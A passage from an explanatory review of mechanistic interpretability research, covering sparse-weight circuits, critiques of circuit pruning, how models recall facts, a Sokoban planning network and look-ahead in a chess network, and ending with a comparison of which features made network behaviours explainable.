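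The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It does the task almost perfectly when every other node is fixed at its average. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that the model fails without these edges. The researchers also checked the claim that the query is constant. Across the training data, replacing the query with a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query.

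This is a level-three explanation of the whole task, but it doesn't cover everything these components do. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in this circuit. Gao and colleagues found that some but not all of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training data.

### Counting brackets

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with `]` or, if the list is nested inside another, with `]]`. An attention head in layer 2 detects opening brackets. Its query is close to zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and computes an average:

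depth signal ≈ number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens

A head in layer 4 then uses this signal as its query. The head becomes active only when the signal exceeds a threshold, and its output promotes `]]`.

An average is a poor way to measure depth, and Gao and colleagues used this weakness to predict which inputs would fool the model. The numbers below are invented, with a threshold of 0.15:

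| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |

Both predictions were correct. A code comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and the model closed very long nested lists with only `]`. The long lists caused errors in both the pruned circuit and the complete model. They also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those dense models rely on an average too.

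This account is less complete than the one for quotation marks. The researchers removed some components by hand because they seemed redundant, and rescaled others to compensate. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, while the components they left out have another 1,217.

Gao and colleagues have only a rough account of a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token `set()` that follows it. When `current` appears again, a later head finds the matching name and copies the type. The two heads are linked in much the same way as those in an induction circuit. The researchers had picked these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day.

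### Circuit size, capability and cost

On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code.

Larger models reduce this conflict. When Gao and colleagues widened a model without adding nonzero weights, it predicted code better and its circuits shrank. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron. But the researchers couldn't keep circuits this simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

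The other obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Gao and colleagues expect that weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the capabilities of leading models.

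These networks provide examples of full explanations, down to single weights, for a few simple tasks. But the networks are far weaker than the models that companies deploy, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small networks remain unexplained. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to look for the same mechanisms in stronger dense models.

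### Whether pruning finds the real mechanism

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on models trained on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks, though the advantage was less consistent on a third, about question marks. Drori then found several signs that pruning can produce a circuit the model doesn't use.

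In one test, the circuit had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", which makes no sense as English. Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the equivalent "he" and "she" circuit. In another case, a head in the original model attended strongly to the name, but the pruned circuit attended equally to every token and computed the answer another way.

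A simplified version of the indirect-object task gave the clearest evidence. In a sentence with two names, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that used only this wrong rule, and these failed when both names had the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have relied on that rule.

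Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The results also don't transfer directly to Gao's circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. The bracket circuit has support beyond its score, since it predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, the stricter test that Redwood applied to induction heads.

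In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied weights individually instead of pruning the network. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "the token is `import` or `from`". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered little. The rule also had to work on new text.

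About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one of Gao's models passed. The fairest comparison is between Drori's sparse and dense models, which share an architecture and training data. Their pass rates were 9.6% for sparse and 1.5% for dense. Sparse training therefore seems to make weights easier to interpret, although most still had no simple rule. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

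### Bridges to dense models

To apply their method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates it back.

Besides training for accurate translation, the researchers ran hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other at a single bridge, and trained the sparse model so that these hybrids gave the same predictions as the dense model. This encourages the two models to perform similar computations at each layer as well as produce similar final answers.

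They tested the bridges by steering a four-layer dense model. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted string. They then translated that change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activity. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that helps determine whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was in the expected direction but weaker.

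Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Each test changed one channel, so it shows that the dense model uses similar information, but not that it has the same circuit.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in dense and sparse models. They trained versions of a transformer with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs. Circuits from the dense version and from a version with 75% of its weights set to zero shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Their lists of important attention heads overlapped much more, but mostly because of how the procedure broke ties between heads with equal scores. As with repeated searches of a single model, different connections are only weak evidence of different mechanisms.

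### Cheaper ways to get sparse circuits

Several groups have tried to get small circuits without training a weight-sparse model from scratch. (Others look for them among the neurons of ordinary models.) Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix of a dense model as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A B

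The numbers passed from A to B act as new units, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way and then fine-tuned the nonzero weights. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained to be sparse from the start, with a loss of 3.44 against 3.45, but needed less than 1% as much training text. However, both models had about 27 million nonzero weights in these matrices, or roughly one in three, so they were much less sparse than Gao's sparsest models. On larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time.

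Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse instead of the weights. They gave every attention link between two tokens an on/off gate, then fine-tuned existing models to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near its original level. A 7-billion-parameter model kept 0.44% of its links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the fine-tuned models needed up to 100 times fewer edges. Sparse attention could also make it easier to identify the heads behind each arrow in an attribution graph, because fewer heads contribute to it.

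A third approach limits how many neurons can be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at any token. They searched for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. For 14 of these, a circuit of at most 50 neurons assigned the correct word at least 95% of the probability that the full model assigned it, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

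Most of the neurons Korznikov and colleagues examined had a clear meaning, so the researchers could test whether other methods recover these neurons. They trained a transcoder, the kind of network used to build attribution graphs, to imitate one of the MLPs. For each real neuron, they compared the vector it adds to the residual stream with the most similar vector in the transcoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.71, compared with 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder may therefore recover a model's neurons only approximately, even when they have clear meanings.

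## Two harder cases: recalling facts and planning in games

Researchers have explained much more about how a network solves levels of the puzzle game Sokoban than about how a model recalls facts, although recall looks easier to explain. A model only has to retrieve a stored fact to complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", while solving a Sokoban level requires working out a long series of moves.

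### Which sport an athlete plays

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, keeping only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about golf, which showed the model that the answer should be a sport without favouring any of the three.

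The Google DeepMind team reduced the model's method to three steps:

1. **Joining the name.** In the first two layers, attention heads copy the first name to the position of the surname. For two-token names, the result is roughly a vector for "Michael" plus a vector for "Jordan".
2. **Lookup.** The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear formula can read the sport.
3. **Extraction.** Later attention heads, mainly head 20 in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt.

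The team explained much of the extraction step from the weights. Multiplying that head's OV matrix by the unembedding rows for the three sports gives a formula for reading the sport. When this formula replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, it identified the sport of 98% of the athletes. When the researchers also removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards, accuracy was 85% with the lookup ending at layer 6, and up to 94% with more layers included.

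This left five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that turn a name into a sport. The researchers knew the inputs and outputs of these layers but mostly failed to explain the computation in between.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The lookup has to detect the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", rather than add a separate contribution from each name. A model that only added contributions couldn't mark both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players without also marking "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". Claude 3.5 Haiku needs lookup features to add 6 and 9 for the same reason. A single neuron can detect the combination by computing ReLU(M + J − 1), where M and J are 1 if the corresponding name is present and 0 otherwise.

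Google DeepMind's researchers first proposed that many neurons do this independently, each for a different group of athletes. A neuron for both Jordan and Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but such errors would average out over many neurons. This hypothesis made three predictions, and all of them failed:

- The five MLP layers should work in parallel. But blocking the paths between them damaged performance, especially the paths from layer 2.
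- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. But across nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one fact hardly predicted its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the years of his NBA draft and an Olympics.
- The neurons that influence the extraction head directly should detect the combination of names themselves. But most of them relied on earlier layers that had already detected it.

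For the third test, the researchers measured how far activity for the full name exceeds what the two names contribute separately:

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither name)

Here E is the average activity. The excess is 0 for a neuron that only adds, and 1 for a neuron that outputs 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise. Neurons that directly influenced the extraction head produced a median of only about 23% of the excess that reached it.

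The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", has two stages. Early layers turn each name into a distinctive pattern, so that "Michael Jordan" no longer resembles "Michael Smith", and later layers attach a sport to each pattern. In its pure form, the hypothesis predicts that a linear classifier can't identify the sport until the second stage, and that the first stage processes real and invented names the same way. Both predictions were wrong. A classifier could identify the sport with about 50% accuracy before the lookup, compared with 33% for guessing, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for the names of known athletes.

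There was some evidence of scrambling. The MLPs went 60–70% of the way to destroying the additive structure of the joined names, compared with 20–40% for MLPs with random weights. The model may therefore mix scrambling and lookup, but the researchers found this weaker hypothesis very hard to test.

They did find one useful neuron, in layer 5, which was usually more active for baseball players. Ablating it raised the model's loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text, it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

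### Why memorised facts may have no intermediate steps

After these failures, Google DeepMind's researchers argued that there may be no intermediate steps to find. In a pure memorisation task, known examples don't help with new ones. Knowing LeBron James's team, for example, doesn't reveal Donovan Mitchell's. Properties that many athletes share, such as the first name George, don't determine which sport they play, while a property that does, such as being Michael Jordan, applies to only one person.

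On any finite set of inputs, a neuron's activity can be written as a list:

activity = 3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

The same is true of a neuron in an image classifier, but its list may have a shorter description, such as "there is a vertical edge on the left". The researchers argue that no shorter description exists in pure memorisation, so the calculation can't break down into steps that mean something to a person.

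This argument gives a reason to expect an unreadable lookup, but it doesn't prove that every lookup must be one. A network could, for example, use one neuron per athlete, although this would be an inefficient way to store many facts. The sports task also isn't pure memorisation, because some surnames are a clue to the sport.

### Later work on factual recall

Research since 2023 has revealed more about how models retrieve facts than about how they store them. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that several independent mechanisms each add to the logit of the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, in which features for particular tokens lead to features for more abstract concepts, such as discussion of basketball. The graph identifies features involved in recall, but it doesn't show how the original MLP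 neurons store the association.

Other researchers have built fact-storing MLPs by calculating the weights directly instead of training them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) identified a simple encoder–decoder mechanism whose capacity grows with the number of parameters the same way a trained MLP's does. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several studies in which trained models stored facts at close to the best possible rate as they grew. A constructed MLP shows one way to store facts efficiently, but trained models with equal capacity may use a different method.

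Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to the pessimistic view in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran several prompts and chose the neuron with the strongest and steadiest response. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to most misspellings of his name.

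When the researchers multiplied this neuron's activity by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind. In another experiment, they took questions the model could answer, replaced the name in each with "X", gave X the average representation of an entity, and switched on the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched on the wrong neuron.

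The second experiment is more convincing. A neuron that is inactive for Trump stays inactive when multiplied by −3, so it's unsurprising that the model could still recall facts about Trump. Reversing and tripling a neuron's activity is also a more drastic change than removing it.

These results are hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's finding that different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. The two teams studied different models and used different interventions, and Yona and colleagues found weaker effects in the other six models they tested. Their results suggest that some lookups have a readable intermediate step, "this is Obama". But that step applies to only one entity, and Yona and colleagues don't explain how the model gets from it to the name of Obama's spouse.

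### How a Sokoban network represents a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning. The network received rewards for placing boxes on targets and finishing levels, but nobody programmed it to plan. Earlier work had found that it solved more levels when it had extra time before the first move, which suggested that it had learned to plan.

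This is a convolutional network, not a transformer, so each layer applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square of the board. It is also recurrent, so it carries a hidden state from one step to the next. Its three layers each run three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each holding one number per square.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 represent planned paths. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Researchers can therefore read much of the plan from the channels. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions.

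### Extending a plan and dropping it

The network builds a plan in four steps, which overlap in time:

1. Kernels that read the image activate path channels near the boxes and targets.
2. Plan-extension kernels copy this activity to the next square, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels turn corners, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it.
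3. Walls and targets contribute negative activity, which stops the path.
4. Where short-term channels for different directions compete on one square, they suppress each other until the strongest wins.

Suppose a box is in column 1 of an empty row and its target is in column 5. The box needs a push to the right from each of columns 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the network starts by marking columns 1 and 4, one extension from each end adds columns 2 and 3 and completes the path. In simplified form, the rule is

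new R(x) = R(x) + w R(x − 1) + w R(x + 1) − obstacle(x)

where R(x) is the activity for pushing right from column x, w is a positive weight, and obstacle(x) is positive if something blocks column x.

The same rule removes bad plans. At a wall, R(x) becomes negative, which lowers the activity of neighboring squares. Repeating the rule carries the negative values back along the path. In one level, a path ran into a wall, and the negative activity spread back to an earlier junction. This weakened the direction the network had chosen there, and a different branch grew until it connected the box to the target.

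### Interventions on the planner

Experiments support this account. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step, the network solved 57.6% fewer levels. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced the number of levels solved by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the box and agent path channels changed the next move as intended in 88.1% of cases.

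They also tested individual mechanisms. Removing the kernels through which "down" and "right" suppress each other left two competing plans active. Making the activity at a wall positive stopped the network from abandoning a bad path, and it planned a route through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, similar changes blocked the loss of neighbouring activity 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

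The mechanism also predicted an unusual choice. The network normally finds short routes, apparently because they connect first rather than because it compares lengths. When the researchers gave it two partly built paths of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares from completion, it chose the longer one. It chose the shorter one when the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two.

On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, plans faded before they reached their destination. The original network couldn't solve a zigzag level wider than 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and extend plans by 1.2 allowed it to solve versions up to 25 squares wide. (For these tests, the researchers had to replace the network's final layers, which accept only one board size.)

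This is close to a level-three explanation of how the network builds a plan. The explanation uses the weights, and it isn't limited to one prompt or board because the kernels are the same everywhere. The researchers also found path channels and similar kernels in four more networks trained from different starting weights.

But they describe the work as partial. They couldn't interpret 21 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. They also didn't test whether the mechanisms they describe could play the game on their own, so there is no overall faithfulness score.

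### Look-ahead in Leela

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied only the network, a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token. They selected 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version couldn't.

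In these puzzles, the player moves first, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. Jenner and colleagues found three signs that the network considers this third move when choosing the first:

- They patched in activity from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends typically had the effect of lowering a 50% probability for the right first move to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had less than a third of this effect on the log odds.
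- One attention head carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, removing this single link would lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less.
- A simple classifier could read the third move's destination from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network processes some positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. But the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues had identified was most important when the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to. When all three moves ended on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

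This evidence reaches level two for a few heads. It shows that future moves influence Leela's choice of move, but not how Leela generates those future moves or selects the best line. The Sokoban account covers both how the network builds a path and how it chooses between paths.

Even a full account of look-ahead wouldn't always predict Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. Look-ahead still worked, but late layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

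### Does structure matter more than difficulty?

Explaining one part of the Sokoban planner covers more of its behaviour than explaining one part of the athlete lookup does. A single description of a plan-extension kernel applies at every square and every step, but learning how Pythia connects Tim Duncan to basketball wouldn't reveal how it connects George Brett to baseball. This supports the suggestion that compressible structure, meaning a short rule that accounts for much of a calculation, matters more for tractability than how impressive the behaviour looks.

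Researchers lack a short description of how some 50,000 neurons match 1,500 athletes to their sports. A list of the athletes and their sports is short enough to write down and would predict the right answers, but it wouldn't explain how the neurons produce them.

A task with simple rules doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism either. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of language models' weights associated with memorisation. The models became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but largely kept their logical reasoning and their ability to find facts in a supplied text. Models may therefore rely on narrow, memorised components even for arithmetic, as Haiku does with its table of single-digit sums. An explanation can be short only if the network's method is structured as well as the task.

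The strongest reason for doubt is that the Sokoban network is small and learned only one game. Researchers could inspect all its channels by hand, whereas Pythia uses its neurons for every kind of text. The Sokoban network's design also preserves the board's layout and applies the same kernels at every square, so some of its structure was there before training. Chess also has compact rules and rewards looking ahead, but researchers have explained much less of Leela, a larger chess network with a less convenient design.

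One experiment helps separate the effect of size from that of structure. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind also trained networks with only one or two MLP layers to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. These small, single-task networks were no easier to interpret, which suggests that memorisation is an obstacle even in small networks, although the team didn't publish the experiments in detail. The opposite case would be a planner inside a large general-purpose model, and nobody has explained one as fully as the Sokoban planner. Haiku's rhyme planning comes closest, but researchers have traced it only in short poems and mostly at level two.

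## Which features made these behaviours explainable

Depending on the behaviour, researchers have identified which parts of the network matter (level 1), worked out what each part does (level 2), shown how the weights do it (level 3), or proved a bound on what the explanation misses (level 4).

| Behaviour | Network and size | Level reached | Performance accounted for | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
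| Copying repeated text | transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs | 3 for the main path | 35% of the induction heads' benefit, or 86% with a refined account | contributions from other first-layer heads |
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 2 | 87% of the logit difference | the MLPs, and sentences that repeat both names |
| Modular addition | one-layer transformer, 512 neurons | 3, and 4 for part of a related network | 95% of the variance in the logits | a useful proof for the whole network |
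| Finding the largest of four numbers | one-layer transformers without MLPs | 4 | proved accuracy of 95%, against a true 99.9% | shorter proofs give weaker guarantees |
| Adding numbers below 100 | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size not public) and open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters | 2, partly 3 | no overall figure for Haiku | how the model recognises that it should add |
| Planning a rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | not measured | why later attention heads fetch the plan |
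| Breaking a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | close to 3 | no overall figure | how earlier line lengths become one width |
| Closing a string in Python | weight-sparse transformer | 3 | nearly all, with 12 nodes | what the same parts do in other tasks |
| Recalling an athlete's sport | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 3 for much of the readout, 1 for the lookup | the readout is right for 98% of athletes | how five MLP layers find the sport |
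| Solving Sokoban | convolutional network, 96 channels | close to 3 | no overall figure | how the network switches between boxes |
| Looking ahead in chess | Leela, 109 million parameters | 2 for a few heads | not measured | how the network generates and compares moves |

The performance figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. For example, the 87% for GPT-2 small comes from a test that left all the MLPs running, while the 95% for modular addition describes every logit on every possible input.

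### One-token answers and matched prompts

A one-token answer lets researchers measure the effect of patching with a single number, the logit difference. They can then use gradients (how sensitive that number is to each activation) to estimate the effects of patching every connection at once. This method, attribution patching, takes only a few runs of GPT-2 small per prompt, while patching each connection separately takes about 32,000. Sharkey and colleagues caution that these estimates may not be accurate enough.

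A scorable answer makes it easier to find the relevant parts of a network, but it isn't enough to explain how they work. The athlete prompts had one-token answers, yet the lookup remains unexplained. A rhyming line has no single right answer, so Lindsey and colleagues traced one word at a time and generated hundreds of lines. They reached level two, as Wang's group did with names.

Pairs of prompts that differ in one fact have similar limits. They help only when they vary something the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues could rewrap the same text at any width, but patching helped little until they knew which quantities to look for. They had first looked for a mixture of line width and current position, which Haiku represents separately. Such pairs are also not essential, since for modular addition, Nanda and colleagues relied on the weights and the full set of inputs instead.

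### An algorithm that people can guess

The name task has an obvious solution, which is to find the name that doesn't repeat. The obvious way to do modular addition is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is too large, but the network combines waves instead. Researchers still explained modular addition more deeply than the name task, so they don't need to guess the algorithm beforehand.

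Researchers who guess the wrong algorithm can end up looking for something the model doesn't contain. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested whether language models add by carrying a 1, as children learn to do. For example, 17 + 25 needs a carry, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If a model stores the carry, copying its value from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65% of such tests at the best layer. In Gemma-2 2B, the results were no better than chance.

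The researchers' guess about multiple-choice questions worked much better. They proposed that a model first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. When they swapped the position, Llama gave the predicted answer up to 91% of the time.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that these methods can't detect. The first possibility fits the finding that Haiku can add 36 and 59 without a carry. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) raises the related concern that methods working down from a proposed algorithm can't discover one that nobody specified in advance.

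### Work done by attention

Researchers can often guess an attention head's role from its attention pattern, which shows which tokens the head draws on. A layer of neurons has no equivalent pattern to inspect. In the athlete study, Google DeepMind's team explained much more of what the attention heads did than of how the MLPs performed the lookup in the same model.

Attention isn't necessary, though. The Sokoban network has none, and its intermediate steps were visible because its channels are laid out like the board. Yip and colleagues explained how an MLP's weights double an angle, and they could see the intermediate steps because most neurons in their networks follow a simple wave.

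Attention patterns can also mislead. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined four tasks in three language models and found heads that had the expected pattern but no causal role, and others whose removal improved performance.

Focusing on attention may also leave out much of the mechanism. Li and Subramani found that whole MLP layers made up only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. In the circuits that one method produced for two Gemma-2 models, the MLP share was over 90%. This may be partly because a whole MLP layer is a much larger unit than one attention head.

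### Exact mathematical structure

A few waves can capture the exact structure of modular addition, while no comparable rule links athletes to their sports. But structure helps only if researchers look for it in the right form. For example, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication (a × b mod p) used all frequencies about equally. It didn't attempt a full explanation.

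*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this apparent disorder to the way researchers had ordered the numbers. When p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of one suitable number, modulo p. For p = 7, that number can be 3:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power of 3, mod 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

4 and 5 can be multiplied by looking up their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, and adding them to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so an exponent of 9 is equivalent to 3, and the entry for 3 is 6. This matches direct multiplication, since 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

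Multiplication becomes modular addition of exponents. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's embedding contains only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clear groups. A network that looks disordered may therefore have a simple mechanism that the usual analysis misses.

### A narrow set of inputs

Nanda's group could test their network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁷⁰ possible prompts of 15 tokens. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC search algorithm, called it intractable to explain a language model's behaviour on all inputs. Researchers therefore focused on individual tasks.

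Being able to check every input isn't enough to fully explain a behaviour. Researchers have run several language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but their accounts of how the models add are still less complete than the account of modular addition in a one-layer network. One likely reason is that a language model uses the same weights for many other tasks, while the one-layer network only does modular addition. The range of tasks a network has learned seems to matter more than the number of prompts researchers study.

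A narrow set of prompts can also make an explanation look more general than it is. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for their box task using only questions about the first object in the prompt. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Across all tasks, there were 136 pairs of task variants, and in only 43 of them did each variant's circuit work on the other variant.

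For completing repeated sequences, however, all nine pairs worked in both directions. Line breaking also didn't depend on a narrow set of prompts, since Gurnee's group used varied prose at 28 line widths.

### A small network

Some kinds of analysis are practical only because a network is small, such as inspecting all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand or proving a bound. A larger network may also use a more complex mechanism for the same task. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and found that a few heads had most of the direct effect on the chosen name, as in GPT-2 small. But some of these heads didn't attend to either name, which suggested a more complex mechanism.

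But size alone doesn't determine how well a behaviour can be explained. Researchers have explained line breaking in Haiku, a production model, more deeply than the name task in GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind's small networks that memorised random labels were no easier to interpret than Pythia. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 study that identified a circuit for multiple-choice questions in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Comparing modular addition with ordinary addition can't isolate the effect of size, because those networks also differ in their training and in how many other tasks they do.

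Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the line-breaking mechanism is so clear because Haiku does the task so well. Predicting line breaks is a natural task for a model trained on text, and even tiny models can do it with enough context. But doing a task well doesn't guarantee a clear mechanism. GPT-2 small also does its task well, almost always ranking the right name above the wrong one, and the athlete study included only athletes whose sport Pythia could identify correctly.

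Line breaking is also easier to study because researchers can calculate the relevant quantities for any text and look for them directly in the network. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this approach is time-consuming and would be difficult for concepts that don't correspond to a known number.

### Causes and selection effects

The explained cases share features partly because researchers selected for those features. Wang and colleagues picked the name task because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery*, researchers usually choose a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit will be easier to interpret. If researchers study only tasks with one-token answers, every success will have a one-token answer, whether or not that makes a behaviour easier to explain.

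Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. They warn that it gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be to explain.

Selection also affects what gets published. Gao's group described three circuits that looked simple, out of 20 tasks, and Lindsey's published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight. Failed attempts are seldom published. Google DeepMind's report on athletes is a useful exception because the task seemed to have several advantages, including one-token answers, prompts that differed only in the name, and a set of only 1,500 athletes.

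Experiments that change one property of a network are better evidence of what makes a behaviour explainable. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits for the same tasks in sparse models than in dense ones, so the choice of tasks can't be the only reason some behaviours have been explained.

That comparison is evidence that sparse connections make a behaviour easier to explain, and the failure with random labels suggests that regular structure does too. The evidence is weaker for one-token answers, matched prompts and guessable algorithms. These features make a behaviour convenient to study, but researchers have explained some behaviours that lacked them and failed to explain others that had them.

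### Scores on a benchmark

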